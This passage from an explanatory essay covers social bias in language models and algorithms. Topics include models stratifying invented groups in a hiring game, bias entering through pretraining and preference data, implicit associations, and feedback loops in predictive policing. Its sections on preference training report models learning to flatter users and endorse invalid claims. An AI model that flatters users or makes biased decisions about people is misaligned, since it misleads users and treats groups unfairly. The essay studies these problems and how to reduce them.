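The strongest test would use groups about which no data exist. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by giving language models a hiring game that psychologists designed for people.

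The model plays a consultant to the mayor of a fictional town. In each of 40 rounds there is one vacancy and four new applicants, one from each of four invented groups called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model gets no other information about the applicants. It picks one, is told whether the hire succeeded, and gets a point if so. The 20 possible jobs fall into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Typical examples are doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't given this figure.

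Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in its own class of jobs with a stratification index:

SI = E_r [ H(U) − E_g [ H(p_{g,r}) ] ].

Here p_{g,r} is the distribution of group g's hires over the four classes in run r, and E_g and E_r are averages over groups and runs. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if all the hires are in one class and 2 if they are spread evenly over the four. U is that even distribution. The index therefore ranges from 0, for no separation, to 2, for complete separation.

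If a group has ten hires, with seven in one class, two in another and one in a third, its entropy is 1.16 and it contributes 0.84 to the index. If nine are in one class and one is in another, it contributes 1.53. Even random hiring gives an index above zero, because a small number of hires is rarely spread evenly across classes.

| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
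| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

On average, the frontier models scored about 65% higher than people. The human figure comes from 200 participants in the original psychological research, and Wu and colleagues ran each model 30 times with each type of prompt.

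### Did the models already have a preference?

If a language model already associated the name "Tufa" with doctors, the same group should get the same jobs in every run. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across runs, using a measure that is higher when the pattern changes more. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which suggests that the pattern mostly arose from what happened in each run. When the researchers instead used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with stereotyped jobs, two models still separated the groups strongly, but the measure fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models there were mainly reproducing associations they already had.

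Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, it scored only 0.30 on this measure with the invented groups, so its extreme stratification may partly reflect a consistent preference. Wu and colleagues also asked each model for single hires with no history and combined 400 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 on the stratification index when answering directly. This also suggests a preference, because random choice would score only about 0.02 with 400 hires spread fairly evenly over the groups. Wu and colleagues treat 0.234 as safely below the random score of 0.25, but that score was for 40 hires. When the models reasoned first, they scored between 0.026 and 0.081, so the claim that they started without preferences is much more convincing for those runs.

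### Too little exploration

Anyone who makes repeated choices has to divide them between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (repeating what has worked). Suppose an employer assumes at first that every group has an even chance of success in a class of jobs, and after s successes in n hires from a group, changes that group's estimate to (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a doctor from one group, the Tufas, is hired and succeeds, the estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, while the untried groups stay at 1/2. An employer who always picks the highest estimate will then keep hiring Tufas unless their failures outnumber their successes. If every group's true success rate is 90%, the chance of that ever happening after a first success is (1/9)², or about 1%, so the employer will almost certainly never learn that the other groups would have done just as well.

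People do this too. Participants in the original research kept repeating choices that had succeeded early, and afterwards they rated some of the invented groups as more competent or caring than others, although they belonged to none of the groups and had no earlier reason to dislike any of them.

Newer and larger models separated the groups more than older and smaller ones in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a common test for social stereotypes in single answers, tended to do worse in the hiring game. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes" and so depend more on the few results they have. Tech Brew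 quotes a co-author as saying of the models that generalising from limited data is "a lot of what they're optimized for".

The game leaves out most of what an employer would know, but audits of real hiring tools also find racial gaps, including an audit of 4 million applications, according to Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Wu and colleagues found similar separation when models assigned refugees to cities (average score 1.13) or conscripts to military camps (1.26).

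### Which changes reduced the separation

Asking the models to reason before answering usually lowered the index slightly, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, made no clear difference for three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen, improved to 0.91, still above the human score.

Lowering the success rate to 10% made GPT-4o's assignments nearly random. This fits the explanation above, because an employer whose first hire fails has a reason to try another group. But when Wu and colleagues gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

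More information about the candidates also helped, especially if it was relevant. In the refugee version, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. The models could then attribute a success to something other than ethnicity. The result may still be unfair, since age and education can themselves be grounds for unfair treatment.

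Telling the models to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, only partly worked. The most effective change was a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of jobs. The first Tufa hired in a class earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini separated the groups less than random assignment did, and less than people did when offered the same bonus. This isn't very surprising, because the bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures.

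In a version where the groups really did differ, each being best at a different class of jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. An employer would therefore have to know whether the groups differed before deciding whether to use it, and the models were poor at detecting such differences. When success rates ranged from 75% to 90%, two models identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four groups. That test was very hard, however, because even a perfectly even spread of hires would give each group only two or three trials in each class of jobs, too few to identify the best group reliably.

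### Bias among many agents

A group of models can also develop a bias that none of them shows alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language-model agents play a naming game, in which players repeatedly meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. Neuroscience News' *AI's Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* describes the interactions as limited, with no central coordination. The whole population still settled on a shared name, and it could strongly favour a particular name even when individual agents had no such preference.

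An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a new agent chooses names A and B equally often, so a test of single agents finds no bias. But after a mismatch, an agent that said B switches to A 60% of the time, while an agent that said A switches to B only 40% of the time. Each mismatch adds 0.2 users of A on average, so over many meetings A will tend to displace B. A developer who tested each agent only before it met the others would miss this bias.

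The experiment shows that approving each model separately isn't enough if a company plans to let many of them negotiate or share recommendations about people. It doesn't demonstrate discrimination, because a preference for one name over another harms nobody.

### Do people's goals explain it all?

The objection that algorithmic bias is ultimately human also applies to this evidence, because people chose the objectives. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) attributes what it calls design-driven bias to decisions by designers and organisations, including decisions about what to optimise. Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that bias "isn't a problem of the algorithms themselves", because the failures come from how power and opportunity work in the technology industry.

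People remain responsible for objectives they could change. Stinson gives the example of YouTube, which optimised its recommendations for watch time. She finds no evidence that its developers expected this to promote radical content, but they could still change the objective once they knew that it did.

The objection explains the hiring game less well. The instruction to make as many good hires as possible mentioned no preference between groups and could be followed without separating them. With a 90% success rate everywhere, a consultant can expect 36 successful hires out of 40 whether each group gets its own class of jobs or all four groups are spread evenly. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 received the same goal and the same kind of feedback, yet one separated the groups over eight times as much as the other. Since the goal allowed both results, the difference must come from how the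 models pursued it.

The training data may still have contributed. Language models learn from human writing, and they may have learned from it to repeat early successes, even though they had no information about Tufas. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found something similar in four studies of economic decisions. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when the reports clearly did not indicate what those people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling, because a model may imitate the behaviour that a paper describes as a mistake.

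## How do human biases enter language models, and at which training stage can they be removed?

A language model such as ChatGPT is trained in several stages, and people supply the material for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, so its predictions reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. In preference training, they adjust it towards the answers that raters like. Bias can enter at any of these stages, and training that stops a model from expressing a bias in one situation may leave the bias intact in others.

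### Word associations

The oldest evidence of bias learned from text comes from word embeddings, which predate chatbots. A program assigns each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "Doctor" and "nurse" get similar lists because both tend to appear near words like "hospital" and "patient".

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used embeddings to repeat the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for people. Test-takers sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers might share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

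An embedding has no reaction time, so the researchers used the closeness of the words instead. They measured it by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, the association is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

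Suppose "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones. Its score is the difference, 0.20. If "wasp" averages 0.12 and 0.25, its score is −0.13. The researchers compare the average score of the flowers with that of the insects. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they reshuffle the words between the two groups many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) includes this permutation test in its account of the method.

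The embeddings came from web text and reproduced every human result the researchers tried. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. Career words were closer to men's names, and family words were closer to women's. The closeness of 50 job titles to feminine words also accurately predicted the percentage of American workers in each job who were women, according to *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by one of the researchers for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

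The embeddings therefore contained prejudices, harmless preferences and facts about employment, all in the same form, and an algorithm has no good way to tell them apart. One reader of the blog post suggested that even an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, because the article would use the words together. A modern language model processes whole passages, so it could also learn that people dispute the association, but it would still learn that the association exists.

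### Training on partisan posts

These similarities between text and embeddings are strong evidence that bias comes from the text. A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the model changes too. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko et al., 2023) applied this test to the tendency to favour one's own group and dislike others.

In one study, 56 language models each completed about 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and another program classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds that a sentence was negative were 115% higher for "They are" than for "We are". In human-written sentences from four collections of web text commonly used for pretraining, the odds were 69% higher.

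Hu and colleagues then took three families of small models and trained them further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "They are" than for "We are". Afterwards, they were 550% higher. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, about 31% of its "They are" sentences would be negative before the training and about 62% after it. One model trained on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". The models also became more positive about "we" relative to "they", but by less.

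To see whether filtering could prevent the change, the researchers retrained the smallest GPT-2 model on different selections of the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "we", half of the negative ones about "they", or half of both made little difference. Removing all of one kind helped more. Removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to about the original model's level or below, even though the model was still learning from partisan posts.

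This is good evidence that the text caused the hostility, because the researchers changed only the text. It is weaker evidence about how well filtering would work in pretraining. Training from scratch was too expensive, so they used extra training instead, and the filtering experiment used a model far smaller than current ones. Their filter scored sentences by how positive or negative the words were, so it would treat "They are poisoning the river" as hostile whether or not the accusation was true. A developer who removed all such sentences from web training data would lose a lot of legitimate criticism. Filters can also discard harmless writing in some dialects, as the hate speech classifiers did.

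### How people's choices become a reward

In preference training, raters usually see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

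If raters choose answer A half the time, the two answers should have equal scores. If they choose it 73% of the time, A should score one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The score predicts which answers raters will choose, regardless of their reasons. If raters tend to choose answers that flatter the user, flattery raises the score, and the language model can learn to flatter people in conversations that no rater saw.

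Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human raters prefer answers that agree with the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. However, truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

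A model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, they used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

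| User's claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The strong preference in Chatbot Arena for answers that endorse invalid moral claims is more worrying. Raters there are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, so they may be rewarding answers that take their side. Anthropic's raters were paid workers who chose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study how values differ. These raters slightly preferred answers that did not endorse invalid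 moral claims.

A developer could therefore reduce the pull toward agreeing with users by changing who rates the answers and what raters are told to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend checking how answers in the data handle valid and invalid claims and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. Their advice matters even if every rater chooses well, because when most users in a dataset are right, most of the best answers will agree with them, and a model could learn that agreement itself earns a reward.

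Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. To test whether this could add bias, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges' instructions played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. An AI judge therefore doesn't necessarily reward flattery more than a person would, but a developer can cause it to reward flattery by asking for qualities that sound harmless.

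### A taste for familiar wording

Raters may also prefer text because it sounds familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily understood statements as more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting slant in preference data typicality bias.

To measure raters' preference for familiar text, researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that were equally correct but differed in familiarity. The pairs came from a dataset where raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The researchers measured familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gave to each answer's wording, since such a model has learned what ordinary text looks like. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful, which means raters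 would favor it about 59% of the time.

That is larger than the effect of any single feature that Sharma and colleagues found, although the methods are not directly comparable. Some of the preference may also be reasonable, because one answer in a pair matched on correctness can still be much easier to follow.

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this preference would do to a model. Suppose the reward for an answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for typical wording,

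r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y),

where p(y) is the pretrained model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typicality. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Among answers of equal quality, the best policy under this reward gives each one a probability proportional to

p(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1 and the most common answers become even more common. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% after pretraining, and γ is 3. Cubing these numbers and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 78%, 17% and 5%.

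The same thing could happen with stereotypes. Suppose a pretrained model makes the nurse a woman in 80% of its stories and a man in 20%, and raters find the first kind more familiar but no better. With γ = 3, the share of women would rise to 98%, even if no rater had a view about who should be a nurse. This example is hypothetical. We can't calculate the true increase by putting the measured α into the formula, because the measured α is based on the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

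Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example answers can produce text that is more or less varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and dataset. But it also states that preference training has reduced variety, and that collecting more preference data does not remove the causes.

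### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A language model's bias can come from its pretraining text, its fine-tuning data, or chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these causes for 32 biases, mostly cognitive ones. They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and the instruction dataset that developers had used for each, then fine-tuned both models on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

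Each bias was scored by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, the neutral question was what share of a resource to allocate. In the other version, the model first had to say whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction the bias predicts.

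The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining (1.327 against 1.183). Models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models with the same instruction data (1.282 against 1.235), and grouping the models at random gave a difference of about 1%. Some biases were also close to zero with one random seed and much stronger with another, so a developer who tests a single run could easily be misled.

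Pretraining thus had more influence than the instruction data, but the 12% difference is not large, and models with the same pretraining still differed considerably. The original models' scores before and after their usual instruction tuning also complicate the idea that the biases were there from the start.

| Bias | OLMo, before | OLMo, after | T5, before | T5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a certain outcome too strongly | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
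| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The biases hardly appeared before instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that instruction tuning brings out. When they swapped the datasets, most versions of OLMo kept their negative scores for the first two biases and most versions of T5 kept their positive ones, which supports this explanation.

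OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so something other than the text might be the cause. This is less likely because the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are about the same size and much more alike in design. The researchers did not test preference training.

Fine-tuning can evidently change a bias a great deal when the data bear directly on it. A little extra training changed the models enormously in the partisan experiment, where the posts were full of hostility towards the other party. The instruction datasets, however, had nothing in particular to do with the 32 biases. Ordinary instruction data mostly teach a model to carry out requests, so they may leave much of what it learned in pretraining unchanged.

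### Models that pass direct tests

Later training removes some biased behaviour. When Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without instruction tuning, the tuned models' text was less hostile towards "they", though not significantly less favourable towards "we". GPT-4 did well on several standard tests of social bias. In one, the question doesn't give enough information to work out which of two people did something, and a biased model might pick the one who fits a stereotype. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, that there was no way to tell, 98% of the time.

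Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 and seven other models a test with a less obvious purpose, adapted from the Implicit Association Test. They gave each model a list of words and told it to write one of two group names after each word. An earlier version of the paper, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, defines the score for school subjects as the share of the words labelled "girl" that are humanities, plus the share of the words labelled "boy" that are sciences, minus 1. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave each name to seven subjects, and five of the seven fitted the stereotype for each name. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one.

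In an example about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

This test can be hard to interpret because the instructions give a model little to base its answer on except the stereotype. A person who rejects a stereotype but knows it well could complete the list the same way. Larger models tended to have higher scores, which might only mean they knew more about what people associate with each group.

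The researchers therefore also tested decisions by having models write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate as the executive. On average, the models made decisions that disadvantaged marginalised groups more than half the time. This bias was weaker than their bias in word associations and did not grow with model size. Models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word lists.

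GPT-4 had shown very little bias in an existing test of separate yes-or-no decisions. Bai and colleagues chose comparisons because psychologists have found that people's hidden biases show more clearly when they choose between two candidates than when they judge each one alone. An employer with one vacancy has to compare candidates, and a model that treats each applicant fairly when judging them separately could still rank them unfairly.

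Bai and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the problem has persisted since. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found biased associations in all ten models they examined, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Stronger associations also predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, which makes it harder to dismiss the word lists as a test of general knowledge.

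### Cheerful stories

A test built around known stereotypes can't find unexpected ones. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) instead had three models write short stories about people of different genders, races and religions in 87 everyday locations. They used another language model to extract each character's traits, then looked for traits that were significantly more common in some groups than in others.

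When a story had two characters, they nearly always cooperated and ended on good terms. This made differences between groups harder to see, so the researchers also asked for stories with both good and bad events, and for stories centred on conflict or disappointment. The associations they found include Asian characters who struggle to communicate and Black characters who are successful entrepreneurs. The second is flattering, so it would probably not be on a list of stereotypes to test for.

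Some of the associations may be due to chance. The researchers tested many traits and kept those whose distribution across groups would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 1,000 traits had no connection with any group, about 50 would still pass such a test. The method is therefore better for finding associations to investigate than for counting how many a model has.

### Prompting and reasoning

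A business that rents a model through the internet can't retrain it, so it usually has to rely on prompts. One option is to have the model reason before it answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether this reduces bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced biased associations by up to 91% in some settings, though the results depended on the model and the kind of bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

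The first of these papers also found that reasoning had a different effect on associations unrelated to social groups, possibly because a model that writes out its reasoning sometimes identifies the task as a test of stereotypes and avoids the stereotyped answer. If so, reasoning might help less in an ordinary hiring task that doesn't resemble a test. A business would have to check this with its own model and kind of decision.

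Zhang and colleagues propose a different prompt for restoring variety. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its usual level and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. It could also undo some of the exaggeration in the nurse example. But the prompt is meant to recover what the model learned in pretraining, so at best it would bring the share of women back to 80%. A user who wanted equal numbers of men and women would have to ask for them.

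### Editing a model's internal representations

Developers who have access to a model's internal numbers can try to remove a bias there. In an embedding, they can find a direction g, of length 1, that runs from words about women to words about men. They then replace each word's list of numbers x with

x′ = x − (x · g)g,

which removes the part of x that lies along g. If "engineer" had a component of 0.3 in the male direction, it now has none. Developers can do something similar to the numbers that a language model computes while it reads a prompt.

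In the CITP post, the researcher objects that such editing "necessarily harms meaning", because the same numbers encode both prejudices and facts. A model without the link between gender and engineering might be worse at answering how many engineers are women. He recommends leaving the representation alone and adding a separate component that controls whether the system acts on what it has learned, much as people can learn not to act on their associations.

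The objection is strongest for a general assistant, which has to discuss prejudice and employment statistics as well as avoid discrimination. A tool that only ranks job applicants has little legitimate use for their gender, so removing that information would do less harm. But other details, such as attendance at a women's college or a gap for maternity leave, could still reveal an applicant's gender, and the developer would need to test whether the rankings had changed.

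Access to a model's internals can also help find biases. Pan and colleagues copied the numbers representing a character from an early layer into a different prompt and had the model write a new story from them. They describe this as a way to reveal tendencies that ordinary stories may not show, but used it only as an exploratory addition to their main method.

### Choosing a stage

Of these remedies, only filtering the pretraining text stops a model from learning an association. If Itzhak and colleagues are right about where most cognitive biases come from, filtering should also have the most lasting effect. They suggest measuring biases throughout pretraining and tracing them to particular examples, which might allow developers to remove less text. But only a model's developer can filter its pretraining text, mistakes are expensive to correct, and a filter that misses half of the harmful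 sentences may achieve very little.

Preference data are much easier to change, and they are the best place to correct biases that come from raters, such as a taste for flattery or familiar wording. Changing them is less effective against an association between race and unpleasant words, because raters may never see an answer that the association affects. They could reject every openly racist answer and still leave the model with the associations that Bai and colleagues found. Developers could add comparisons between similar candidates to the training examples, although a model might then learn to be fair only in comparisons like those.

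Correcting the training data also can't prevent every bias that appears once people use a model. In a hiring game, for example, a model can develop new biases from its early successes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate at which the models wrongly agreed with the user by 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the judges' instructions in their training experiment. A company that adds such profiles to its product could therefore make a model more sycophantic without further training.

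## What happens when a model's outputs shape people and the next dataset?

A feedback loop exists when a model's outputs change the world or the data that later models learn from. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, consistently overestimated flu between 2011 and 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu queries to people who didn't have flu, so the service counted their searches as signs of illness. *To predict and serve?* (2016), an article on policing software by Kristian Lum and William Isaac that the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives this example.

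A loop like the one in the flu example can widen a gap between groups, though that example involved no discrimination. People can use a model's predictions to choose where to gather new data, its advice can change the judgement of people who later supply labels, and its writing can become training text for other models.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

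They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of crime-prediction software, on the records. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, they noted which areas it would have picked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. Up to this point the bias is human, because the algorithm repeated a pattern that police and residents had left in the records.

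Next, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those finds to the records for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere. The extra bias in the simulation came from using the algorithm's own results as evidence about crime, not from any increase in prejudice or crime, so it is algorithmic in the narrow sense. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, class such loops as emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

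Critics objected that PredPol wasn't used to predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the only kind of crime for which police records could be compared with a health survey, and that the feedback loop would make even representative records unrepresentative. Her reply supports the claim about the feedback loop, but the finding about race still depends on the estimates of drug use.

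The simulation also can't show what happened in real cities. According to the news outlet The Markup (2021), it involved no predictions that police had used. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. That could mean that the software did no harm, or that the analysts relied on the same skewed records.

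### Why one district takes over

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, but they learn nothing about the other district.

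Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first find is in A, A has two of the three balls and a 67% chance of getting the next patrol. Another find there raises the chance to 75%. A's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

A longer history makes the result less random but doesn't make it correct. If past policing left 60 records from A and 20 from B, A's long-run share of patrols will average 75%, even though the districts have equal crime. On average, the procedure here preserves the old human bias without increasing it.

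When the crime rates differ, the procedure does add bias. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the police will eventually patrol only B. The table shows this process with invented numbers, where the police divide 1,000 patrols a month between A and B in proportion to the crimes found in each the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Finds in A | Finds in B |
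|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |

If patrols should be proportional to crime, the 11-to-10 split in month 2 is right. But B now has more patrols, and each patrol there still finds more crime, so B's lead in recorded crime grows from 10% to 21%. The police then plan month 3 from that larger lead, and they count the same difference again every month. By month 24, their records show about ten times as much crime in B, though it actually has only 10% more.

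How fast B takes over depends on how much history the police use. If they kept every record and started with 100 from each district, A's records would have to grow to more than three billion times their original number before B got 90% of the patrols. So when the rates are this close and the police use a long history, the old records matter much more than the eventual takeover. But real software stops using old records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, they trained it on only the previous 180 days.

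They also ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In one test they paired the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a district that had 7. By the survey estimates, the first district should have received 61% of the patrols, but the simulated police eventually sent all of them there.

### Correcting for where the police went

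The correction is to divide each district's finds by its chance of getting a patrol. In month 2, A's 47.6 finds (before rounding) become 47.6/0.476 = 100, and B's 57.6 become 57.6/0.524 = 110. The police then split month 3's patrols 476 to 524, as in month 2, and the split stays the same in later months.

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If the police go to A 90% of the time, the method drops 90% of the records of crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In the simulations, this brought the urn close to the right split. It also worked on PredPol without changing the software, although the predictions remained noisy.

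The correction is easier to make early. By month 24, each of the 10 finds in A has to count as ten, so two or three chance finds would noticeably shift the next month's patrols. If the police have stopped visiting A, there are no finds there to reweight. The method also assumes that officers are equally likely to record a crime wherever they see one. If they arrest people in B for things they would ignore in A, the corrected figures will still contain that human bias.

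Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where the police go. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to reports and to crimes the police find would send 53.6% of patrols to B in the example, close to the correct 52.4%. They conclude that reports weaken the loop without removing it, and the remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more. But they assume that reports reflect the true crime rate, whereas Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to call the police varies with how much they trust officers.

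Recommender systems have a similar loop, since users can click only on what the system shows them. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) found just 24 studies that tested a correction in simulations with repeated retraining or on live users. They cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after more rounds of retraining. A single successful test on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a correction will last.

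### People who absorb a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people learn a model's bias. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, which is a slight cognitive bias.

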